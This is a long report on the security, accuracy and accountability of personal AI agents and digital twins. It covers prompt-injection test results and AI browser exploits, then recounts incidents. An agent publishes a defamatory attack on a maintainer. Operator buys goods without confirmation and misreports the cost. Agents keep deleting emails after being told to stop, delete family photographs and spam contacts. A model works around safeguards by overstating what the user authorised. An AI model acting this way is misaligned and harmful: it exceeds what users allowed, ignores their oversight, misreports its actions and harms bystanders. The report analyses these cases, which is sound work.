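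Agents that operate a whole computer through its screen were much easier to attack. In February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. By September, two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in a similar test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Attackers can try more than once, so the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded also matters. The table gives this share.

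| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 200 | 79% | 57% |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 200 | 14% | 14% |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Coding, Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 200 | 95% | 90% |

The safeguards include software that scans web pages and other material for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second check also blocked dangerous actions.

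The coding result matters for personal agents because many of them, including OpenClaw, can run commands. In February, every attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed. For the September test, the security company Gray Swan built a much stronger automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, so the result does not show that the newer model is weaker. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favourable to the attacker than real ones, in which an attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt.

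All the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test actually worked on an older model, Opus 4.8. When a safety filter suspects that a request involves hacking or biology, Anthropic's system can pass it to an earlier model. A user who chose the newest model for its security might therefore get an answer from a model that is easier to attack.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares different companies' models. After 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the best rival and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. But scores on this benchmark can change even when the model stays the same. Opus 5 scored 2.0% when it came out in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added hundreds of new attacks to its data.

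Outside researchers continue to find ways to attack personal agents. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that a University of Washington team tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. In four of them, instructions on one website could make the agent read the user's data on another. Ordinary browsers have blocked websites from reading each other's data since the 1990s. In June, the security firm LayerX got AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safety rules (Mascellino, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, 2026). In July, four teams broke different agents within ten days, including Claude's browser extension (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider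 it tested.

### Why the tests do not show how often agents fail

The eleven cases reported by Shapira and colleagues show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur. The study did not aim to estimate failure rates, and the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. For example, several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded. The twenty researchers were also far more persistent than most people who might message a personal agent.

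Jha and colleagues and Anthropic did count attempts, but their percentages apply only once something has already gone wrong. Every one of the 2,000 runs contained a fault, and Anthropic designed its browser test so that the agent always came across the attack. For an ordinary user, the number of successful attacks to expect in a year is roughly:

successful attacks = attacks the agent encounters × share of those attacks that succeed

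The tests give no information about the first number. They give only a rough idea of the second, because real attackers may be less skilled than Gray Swan's or may invent attacks that no test includes. The models also change quickly. Anthropic had released the successor to Fable 5.1 by November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Even a very low success rate can produce many victims, because an attacker can send the same email to any number of people. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Fable 5.1 worked about 0.1% of the time. If an equally effective email reached a million similar agents, about a thousand would follow the attacker's instructions.

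Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use comes closer to measuring how often agents misbehave in everyday work. It found the model working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 65% in *Agent Meltdowns*, because a single task can involve many responses, the monitoring may have missed some cases, and most everyday tasks do not run into a fault.

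### Who could have protected Maya's files

The impostor in the files case wrote from a new account and blamed a lost phone. The test on Ash shows that this could work, especially because the account had no history with the agent. The test on Jarvis suggests that the agent might have refused a direct request for the friend's diagnosis but still sent the letter containing it.

The impostor could have prevented all of the harm by not lying, and is the only person who intended any of it. Maya and the provider could each have made the lie less likely to work.

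Maya could have kept the letter out of the agent's reach, given the agent the permanent identifiers of her own accounts, and left OpenClaw's default pairing codes on for unknown senders. If she had switched the codes off, or had approved the new account without checking it, she would bear some of the blame. It would be harder to blame her for not knowing that her agent might recognise an impostor in one conversation and obey the same person in another, because even the researchers discovered this only after several failed attempts.

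The provider was in a better position to know. After Shapira and colleagues published their results in February 2026, a company that sold an agent which trusted display names could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable, because one documented failure is enough to show the risk. It is harder to say how much the company should have spent on prevention, because that depends partly on how often such attacks happen.

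Because people do lose their phones, telling the agent to refuse every request from a new account would not fully solve the problem. The provider could have asked Maya to choose a recovery method, such as a second device or a trusted relative, when she set up the agent. It could also have made the agent wait before sending private files to a new account and alert her on every channel she already used. These measures would have to run outside the language model, so that a persuasive message could not get the agent to skip them.

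With free software like OpenClaw, the foundation that maintains it would be responsible for this work, since the company that supplies the model does not control which accounts can reach Maya's agent. The friend could have prevented the leak only by not writing to Maya about the diagnosis.

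## How closely digital twins match their person, and what people think of them

A digital twin can misrepresent its person even without an attacker's interference, because its answers are only predictions of what the person would say. Researchers test these predictions by asking people and their twins the same questions. Most of the tests use surveys, so they measure whether a twin gives the same answers as its person, not whether it could pass for that person in conversation.

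### How developers build a twin

Developers usually build a digital twin by adding information about one person to a general-purpose language model. The simplest method is to put that information in the prompt and tell the model to answer as the person would. Developers can also train the model further on the person's messages or essays, which is called fine-tuning, or let it look up passages in the person's documents each time it answers.

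Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built some of the best-known twins from interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life and opinions. Participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave an AI model the interview, the survey answers or both, but withheld the answers it had to predict.

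*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires. Over four rounds, 2,058 American adults spent an average of 2.4 hours answering questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and shopping. The dataset is public, so several other teams have used it to test twins.

Social media posts are easier to collect but seem less useful. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models did worse with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are old, so the same posts may help current models more.

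### How researchers score a twin

For multiple-choice questions, accuracy can simply be the share of answers that match. For ratings, researchers often use this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the person's answer and the twin's ÷ range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

People don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues repeated the General Social Survey questions two weeks later, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Nobody can expect a twin to predict an answer that the person changes for no clear reason, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. For example, a twin that is right 72% of the time for someone who is 80% consistent gets a "normalised" score of 90%.

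Normalised scores can make a twin seem more accurate than it is. In the Twin-2K-500 study, twins were 71.7% accurate and people were 81.7% consistent with themselves. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of 88%, but random guessing was 59.2% accurate and would have scored 72%. The twins' accuracy was only a little over halfway from random guessing to people's own consistency.

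### Accuracy for individuals and groups

In 2024 Park and colleagues reported that their twins were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a normalised figure, not the share of answers the twins got right.

A revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the unadjusted figures. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and race, were right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). The detailed information helped a great deal with social attitudes, but it did not help with the economic games, which involve traits such as generosity. The twins leaned too far towards the choices that would earn the most money, and their predictions were no better than assuming that everyone played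 like the average participant.

The Columbia "mega-study", *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 1,784 Twin-2K-500 participants returned for 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Twins given a person's full record were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person.

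Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins captured the differences between people perfectly in relative terms, and 0 would mean they captured none. The average was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographics alone, so the extra detail helped the twins reflect differences between people even though it hardly improved their accuracy.

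Group results were mixed too. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, twins reproduced many well-known experimental effects but made some large errors. One question was whether to take a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu that killed 10% of the people who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

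Twins can get a group's average right and still misstate one member's view. Suppose a council asks Maya and four neighbours, and also their twins, how much they support closing their street to cars, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

| Person | Own answer | Twin's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Neighbour A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neighbour B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
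| Neighbour D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |

The twins get the average exactly right, and their accuracy is 1 − 1.2/6, or 80%. But Maya strongly opposes the plan and her twin is neutral. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is 0.20, the same as the average in the mega-study. Guessing 4 for everybody would also have scored 80%.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found this pattern in four real datasets. Predicting the average of the other participants' answers for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because it uses real answers to the question the twin has to predict. But people's inconsistency did not explain most of the twins' errors. Using questions that people had answered twice, the paper estimated that 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of this came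 from people's views on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of it.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. In one, people and twins changed their preferences by similar amounts on average when the same choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains. But the twins were almost no help in predicting which people would differ from the average (a correlation of 0.003). The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached a correlation of 0.222 in an easier test about how Democrats and Republicans see each other.

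These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the questions differ. Ahn and colleagues found that twins matched people's support for policies far better than their answers to other questions, and the General Social Survey asks a lot about attitudes. A twin is probably more reliable about its person's politics than about a choice unlike anything in its data.

### Whether "twin" is the right word

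Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the name itself misleads people. Two of them work at Italy's National Research Council and one at Oxford. Engineers use "digital twin" for a model that sensors keep up to date with a physical object, such as a turbine. Applied to a person, the term could mean three things, each more demanding than the last:

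- The system produces answers that people who know the person could not tell from the real ones.
- It also has the person's knowledge and memories, and acts as one coherent agent in every part of life.
- It also has experiences like the person's own.

Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems fail even the first test. They cite a 2024 study in which experts and blog readers could mostly tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model trained on his work. For the second test, they imagine a model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's writings, which would contain nothing about his friendships or his passion for photography.

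They also object that people change while a trained model stays the same. This is less of a problem for a twin that looks up current documents, or for an agent like OpenClaw that rewrites its own memory. But updating a twin doesn't settle which version of a person it should represent, for example when illness has changed what the person wants.

Some researchers use "digital twin" in a more modest sense. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin's task as answering new questions as the person would, which doesn't require memories or experiences.

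The best reply to Annoni and colleagues comes from a debate about medicine, though it wasn't written as an answer to them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposed system, which they compare to a "digital psychological twin", that would predict which treatment a patient would want if the patient could no longer decide. Relatives often have to make these predictions now, which is stressful, and they are often wrong. On this view, the twin only has to predict better than a relative would, even if it doesn't match the patient perfectly. An early prototype by other researchers reached up to 70.6% accuracy, which is about equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

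This is a good reason to develop the tool, but not to call it a twin. A family that hears "your father's twin refused the operation" may take the refusal as his own decision. Calling the tool a "preference predictor" would make it clearer that it can be wrong.

### Whether people want a twin

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) asked people who do paid online tasks about a digital twin that could answer surveys for them. Of these workers, 48.9% were interested in using one, 28.4% were unsure and 22.8% were unlikely to use one. When asked about owning a twin and earning money from it, 37.5% saw harm to privacy and 28.4% saw a benefit. Many wanted to monitor the twin and to switch between its answers and their own.

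About 61% of the workers said the twin's recommendations often matched their own choices. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since people in Project Deal rated deals made by weak and strong agents as almost equally fair. The workers also had a special reason to like the idea of a twin, because it could spare them repetitive work.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults about AI agents with social skills, from chatbots to robots. Participants were much more willing to support other people's use of such agents than to use them personally. This suggests that approval of a technology is a poor guide to how many people want to use it themselves, though the survey was not specifically about twins. People who want a twin of their own also may not be happy to talk to a friend's.

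### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American adults read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They rated how much blame the user and the AI each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. More than 50 people read each version of the story.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
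|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The second version is the closest to Maya telling her agent to "deal with" the tradesman. Participants blamed the AI more, but still blamed the user a good deal for an innocent request. In another experiment, adding the developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but it didn't reduce how much they saw the AI as one.

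Bank hacking is a much more obvious wrong than a false review, so people might judge Maya differently. Their instincts also don't fit the law well. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, but a jury that mainly blames the software cannot order the software to pay damages.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether people assign credit and blame differently when an AI has learned from its user's own writing. In 2023 they surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, a fictional blogger who wrote a post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one trained on Robin's earlier work, then skimmed it and published it. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

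When the post was helpful, Robin got 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one, except in China, where the difference was not significant. When the post contained harmful disinformation, the type of model made no significant difference to how much participants in the other three countries blamed Robin. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Robin chose to publish the post, whereas Maya never saw the review.

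### When an inaccurate twin wrongs someone

Whether a twin's mistake wrongs the person it represents depends on how its answer is used. If Maya lets a market research company use her twin to estimate average demand, she has little to complain about when the twin gets her taste in coffee wrong. She has a much stronger complaint if someone presents the twin's answer as hers or acts on it. If the council in the example counted her twin's answer as her response, it would erase her objection to the plan, and it could not defend this by saying the average was correct. The same kind of mistake could kill a patient if a hospital relied on a twin that accepted treatments she would have refused.

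Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. But in the revised study by Park and colleagues, when twins were built from both interview and survey data, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently the people themselves answered. A provider that builds twins from little data therefore has less excuse if those twins misrepresent poorer people.

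People who rely on a twin can also be harmed if someone exaggerates its accuracy or hides that it is a twin. A company that buys "digital twins" of its customers should know whether a few demographic facts would predict their answers almost as well. The danger is greater in private life, because a twin can sound like someone without sharing their opinions, and a friend who recognises the voice and the jokes has little reason to doubt that the opinions are real.

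### What consent can cover

Danaher and Nyholm's principle requires informed consent, which a person can't give without knowing how often the twin is wrong about the kind of question it will answer. A score of 85% on a social survey would help her very little in deciding whether to let the twin choose her medical treatment.

Someone who agrees to an interview also needs to know that her twin could reveal opinions she never expressed. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A consent form that mentions only the recorded words would leave out the opinions that can be inferred from them.

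Even if a person accepts the risk that her twin will make mistakes, its predictions are still not her decisions. Earp and colleagues, who defend the treatment predictor, describe a way around this problem that other researchers suggested. The system would draft a patient's instructions for future care while she could still correct and approve them. This approach suits rare decisions with serious consequences.

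Maya can consent only for herself, so friends whose messages help train her twin would keep their own claims, as in the files case.

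## Incidents involving deployed personal agents

Researchers choose the tasks when they test agents and twins, and usually nobody loses much if the software fails. By early 2026 many people had connected agents to their own inboxes, payment cards and family computers, and some publicly described what went wrong. Their accounts also show how people behaved afterwards, including whether anyone apologised or paid.

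### Two profiles on MoltMatch

An AI agent opened a dating profile for Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student and startup founder in California. According to a report by the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Hot bots*, Luo wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do and told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent put him on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. The profile included a promise to "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

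Luo's instruction, read literally, was broad enough to cover this, since MoltMatch was a platform for agents. He also told AFP that he was looking for love. But a dating profile tells strangers what someone is like, and a human assistant would probably have asked before writing one. Luo's agent took a loose instruction further than he meant, much as Maya's agent did when she told it to "deal with" the tradesman. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, asked AFP whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to, but neither explanation quite fits Luo's agent.

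The profile seems to have done little damage, because Luo had no matches when AFP wrote about him. Anyone who had matched with him might have had a stronger complaint than he did, since they could have spent days getting to know him through messages he hadn't written.

Another profile on the site, under the name "June Wu", was fake and used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. It had nine matches and ranked third among the site's "most wanted" people. Chong had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt "very vulnerable, because I did not give consent", and she wanted the profile taken down. Luo could switch off the agent that had misrepresented him, but Chong had no control over the fake profile. Anyone who believed they had matched with her also had grounds to complain.

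Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photographs, because the site let agents only swipe, match, message and tip. This is plausible, but if agents could do only those four things, it isn't clear how Luo's agent opened an account, unless the site created one automatically when an agent signed up. Neither X nor Nectar AI, the company behind the site, had replied to AFP. Chong might have a claim under likeness laws, but she would first have to find the person who used her pictures.

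### An agent with no visible principal

Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer in the case Yao describes, is a volunteer who works on matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent. The project required a human who understood the code to be involved in every contribution. He described what followed in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has reproduced them.

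The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work, searched the internet for personal information about him and published an attack of about 1,100 words. It accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and mixed invented details with real ones. It then posted a link to the attack in the public discussion of its code. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

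MJ Rathbun was not a personal proxy in the strict sense. Somebody had set it up and left it running, but it had its own name, website and accounts and did not claim to speak for anyone. Because its operator was anonymous, Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a retraction, whereas Maya's tradesman can see whose name is on the false review. The operator also had no reputation at stake, while Maya has a reason to watch what her agent publishes because readers will think less of her if it lies.

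Shambaugh drew a similar contrast with the news site Ars Technica, which covered his story using quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew which publication and reporter to blame.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering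 the attack or reading it before publication, and said that when criticism arrived, they gave the agent only one further instruction, to act more professionally.

The agent's personality file may explain its tone. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with a rule against being obnoxious or leaking private information. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file. The operator had access to all the files but did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, or whether a human or the agent had written it.

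It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Its public activity continued day and night for 59 hours, and it published the attack about eight hours into that period. Shambaugh also thought it had researched and written its long posts faster than a human could. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have given it a short instruction at the crucial moment. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control. The operator's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because the version Shambaugh reproduced says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably a slip for "did not".

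Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and no outsider has seen the private logs that could be used to check them.

The operator deserves much of the blame even if their statement is entirely true. They gave an agent a public blog, told it not to consult them, and left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

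A lawsuit would have been much harder. Shambaugh had called the post defamatory in February, but in a March interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he didn't think it was libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging. The tradesman has a better case, since a fraud conviction is a specific fact that customers care about. To identify the operator, Shambaugh would have needed a court to order the code-hosting site GitHub to reveal an email address, and then probably another order for the email company. He did get one remedy without a court when he asked the operator to shut the agent down and its GitHub account became inactive.

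The attack still had some effect. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his account of the incident or the original discussion.

### Agents that harmed their own users

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, and described the test in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and logged it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, and then moved to the delivery service Instacart. While Fowler was away from his computer, it bought a dozen for $13.19. With delivery, other fees and a tip, he paid $31.43. His card app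 alerted him to the purchase, and Operator also reported it but gave the total as $19.68.

Fowler's instruction was much clearer than Luo's because he asked for a search, not a purchase. OpenAI's rules also required Operator to get confirmation before buying anything. The company admitted that the agent made a mistake and promised stricter checks, but Fowler did not report a refund. Instacart bore little responsibility, since it received an order from a customer's account and delivered the eggs.

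In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost emails to her OpenClaw agent. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting old emails. She told it to stop three times from her phone, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was using.

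*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". She seems to have been too hard on herself. She had given a clear instruction and had tried the agent for weeks on unimportant emails. She could have denied it permission to delete, but an ordinary user would not expect an agent to lose a safety instruction because an inbox was large, or to continue after being told to stop.

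Reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue's screenshot shows a command to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Goldman's "entire" is therefore probably an exaggeration, and Yue may have been able to recover messages from the trash.

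The same month, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that it had deleted more than 15,000 photographs, bypassing the computer's trash folder. Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the files from an online backup.

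When the agent asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, Davidov agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. But Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent as explaining that it had deleted what it took to be an empty folder while reorganising the photographs. His approval may therefore have been unrelated to the step that caused the loss. Even if it was related, he had agreed to delete temporary files, not photographs, and a confirmation request protects a user only if it accurately describes what the agent is about to do.

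The photographs belonged mainly to Davidov's wife, who had taken them. Like the friend whose letter was in Maya's inbox, she could lose something because someone else chose to use an agent. She forgave Davidov before he found a way to recover the photographs.

Other agents have affected people outside the user's household. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had used OpenClaw to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed some of his other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). In August, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) reported that an agent had removed someone from a gym's waiting list. People who lose a place this way may never learn that a stranger's agent was responsible.

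### The limits of incident reports

Most of these cases became public because the people involved could attract attention. Fowler writes for a national newspaper, Yue works on AI safety at a famous company, and Shambaugh had the technical knowledge to explain what had happened to him. Someone without an audience might complain to customer service about a $31 order and tell nobody else. People don't report losses they don't notice, such as the poor bargains in Project Deal.

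Several reports of an incident may also rely on one person's account. The AI Incident Database lists six reports about MJ Rathbun, but at least four are posts by Shambaugh, so agreement among them adds little evidence about what the operator did.

Outsiders often cannot check whether an agent acted alone, because the user usually holds the logs and may have reasons to mislead. Someone who ordered an attack can blame the software, and an enthusiast may exaggerate the agent's independence to impress people. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook.

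Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases either, because that would require the number of agents in use and the share of failures that people report. If there were ten reported failures among 200,000 agents, the reported rate would be one for every 20,000 agents. If people reported only one failure in a hundred, the true rate would be one for every 200. Shambaugh wrote in February that OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of computers, but that figure doesn't show how many people used it regularly or what they let it do.

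Incident databases also record an agent's deployer inconsistently. The table compares the AI Incident Database's entry on the egg order (*Incident 1028*) with its entries on the photographs (*Incident 1441*) and MJ Rathbun.

| Incident | Listed as deployer | Listed as harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Egg order | OpenAI and Instacart, among others | Fowler and other users of Operator |
| Deleted photographs | Davidov | Davidov, his wife and his family |
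| Attack on Shambaugh | An unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself | Shambaugh, other maintainers and users of the software |

Fowler and Davidov each gave a company's agent a task, but only Davidov is listed as a deployer. Counting these entries to find out how often users were responsible would therefore partly measure the editors' choices. The third entry lists the agent as one of its own deployers, which doesn't identify a person to hold responsible.

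### Lawsuits and refunds

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a lawsuit or court settlement over the actions of an individual's personal agent. The prominent lawsuits over rogue agents concerned a company's own systems. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, alleging that 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill*).

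OpenAI was testing those agents itself, so there was no user like Maya who might share the blame. A ruling against the company could influence how courts treat agents, but it would not settle how to divide responsibility in a case like hers.

Sebastian Heyneman's payment after his agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship may be the closest thing to a settlement involving a personal agent. He paid much less than the agreed price, but he still paid for a deal he hadn't expected.

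Users may also have to bear smaller losses. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* warned in November 2026 that banks may treat a mistaken purchase as authorised because the customer authorised the agent. On that view, Fowler would have to pay for the eggs, though he never asked Operator to buy them.

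## Payment rules and proposals for sharing the loss

Most people who find an unwanted charge on their card call their bank instead of suing. Under federal payment law and the card networks' rules, the outcome depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment, which can be hard to determine when her agent made it. Google, OpenAI and the card companies have responded by designing better records of what the customer approved.

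### How Google's protocol authorises a purchase

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public specification that any shop, digital wallet or agent company can adopt. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the mandate and whether its text has changed since.

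When the user is present to approve the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works as follows:

1. The agent chooses the goods, and the shop sends it a signed order, called the checkout.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate approves the order and the Payment Mandate approves paying for it. Both are tied to the order by a hash, a short code computed from the order's text that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
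3. A "trusted surface" shows the order to the user and collects her approval. This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model, so a confused or hijacked agent can't approve the order for her.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The company checks it and returns a credential for this payment.
5. The agent gives the shop the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches its order and takes the payment.
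6. The shop and its payment processor issue receipts.

If the user wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of specifying an order. According to the payments company Eco, the limits on payment can include a budget, a list of approved sellers, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates and presents them with the user's open ones.

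| Record | What it contains | Signer if the user is present | Signer if she is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The order and its price | Shop | Shop |
| Open mandates | Limits on the order and the payment | Not needed | User |
| Checkout Mandate | Approval of one order | User | Agent |
| Payment Mandate | Approval to pay for that order | User | Agent |

In a dispute, these records can show what the shop offered, what the user or her agent approved, and what limits applied. AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to decide who pays, and their rules differ.

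An earlier version of AP2 gave examples of how the evidence might be used. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order anyway, her signature is evidence in the shop's favor. If the agent buys the wrong shoes by itself, her signed limits show that it disobeyed. The same version says accountability should nearly always fall on "a real-world entity (user, merchant or issuer)". The issuer is the bank behind the card, and the list does not include the agent's provider.

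The records have two other weaknesses. Before a sale, the shop checks its own order against the user's limits on what to buy, while the wallet company checks only the limits on payment. AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider vouch for an approval in place of the user's own key. The evidence that Maya approved a purchase could then come from a company that might otherwise have to refund her.

### Other payment schemes

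OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases made inside ChatGPT. After the user confirms an order, the shop receives a payment token that only it can use, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The shop still handles delivery and returns. OpenAI shelved its checkout inside ChatGPT early in 2026.

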